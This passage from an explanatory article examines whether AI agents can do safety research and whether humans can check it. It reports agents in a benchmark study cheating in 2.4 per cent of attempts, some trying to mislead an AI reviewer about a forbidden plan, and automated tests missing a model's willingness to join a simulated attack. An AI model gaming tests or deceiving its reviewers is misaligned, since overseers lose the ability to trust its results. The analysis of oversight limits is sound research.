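| AI runs the experiments | 20% | 0% | 20% | 2.5 |
| The same, but checking takes three times as long | 20% | 0% | 60% | 1.25 |
| The same, with no checking | 20% | 0% | 0% | 5 |

The percentages are the share of a year that each project takes. Ten leads could run 25 projects if checking AI's work took as long as checking a junior's, but only 12 if it took three times as long. They could run 50 if they didn't check the work at all, which would tempt an organisation in a hurry. Some employers expect agents to replace juniors, but that alone would add no projects because the field already has more juniors than its leads can supervise.

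The claim that the shortage will shift to people who can choose problems and judge results assumes that agents will stay poor at both. They could improve quickly. In the NeurIPS study, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human graders, so an agent that acted on such criticism might do much better. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work or would reject any paper.

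### Whether anyone would notice faulty research

The claim also assumes that experts can check safety research reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI doubt this in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that even without deliberate sabotage, unnoticed mistakes could make the research dangerously misleading. Experts can agree on whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but less easily on whether a model that behaves well in tests will still do so when it is much more powerful. If AI systems learn to do research from human approval, their remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss.

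Agents may also all make the same mistakes. Suppose five safety studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a blind spot. Five studies by copies of one model could therefore be much less reassuring than five by separate human teams, though human researchers share assumptions too.

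Human researchers also make mistakes, which other sciences usually correct through later experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on later experiments is too dangerous in alignment research, because people might discover a mistake only after releasing a harmful system. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic's automated alignment tests have already missed severe misalignment in one version of a model, which was very willing to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face.

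The benchmark study is better protected because fixed tests decided whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of the cheats resubmitted the same model to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. The search for cheating relied on Opus 4.8, the same model that had cheated, so the 2.4 per cent is a minimum. Agents do not seem ready to take over this kind of checking, because current agents did not locate such tricks well enough in a separate test built by Li and colleagues.

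For research without fixed tests, hiring more experts would help only if experts can find the mistakes. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in AI-written safety studies and counting how many each reviewer finds in a day. They could also give the same studies to people with one year of experience and people with ten, to learn how much expertise the checking requires and therefore how many people could do it.
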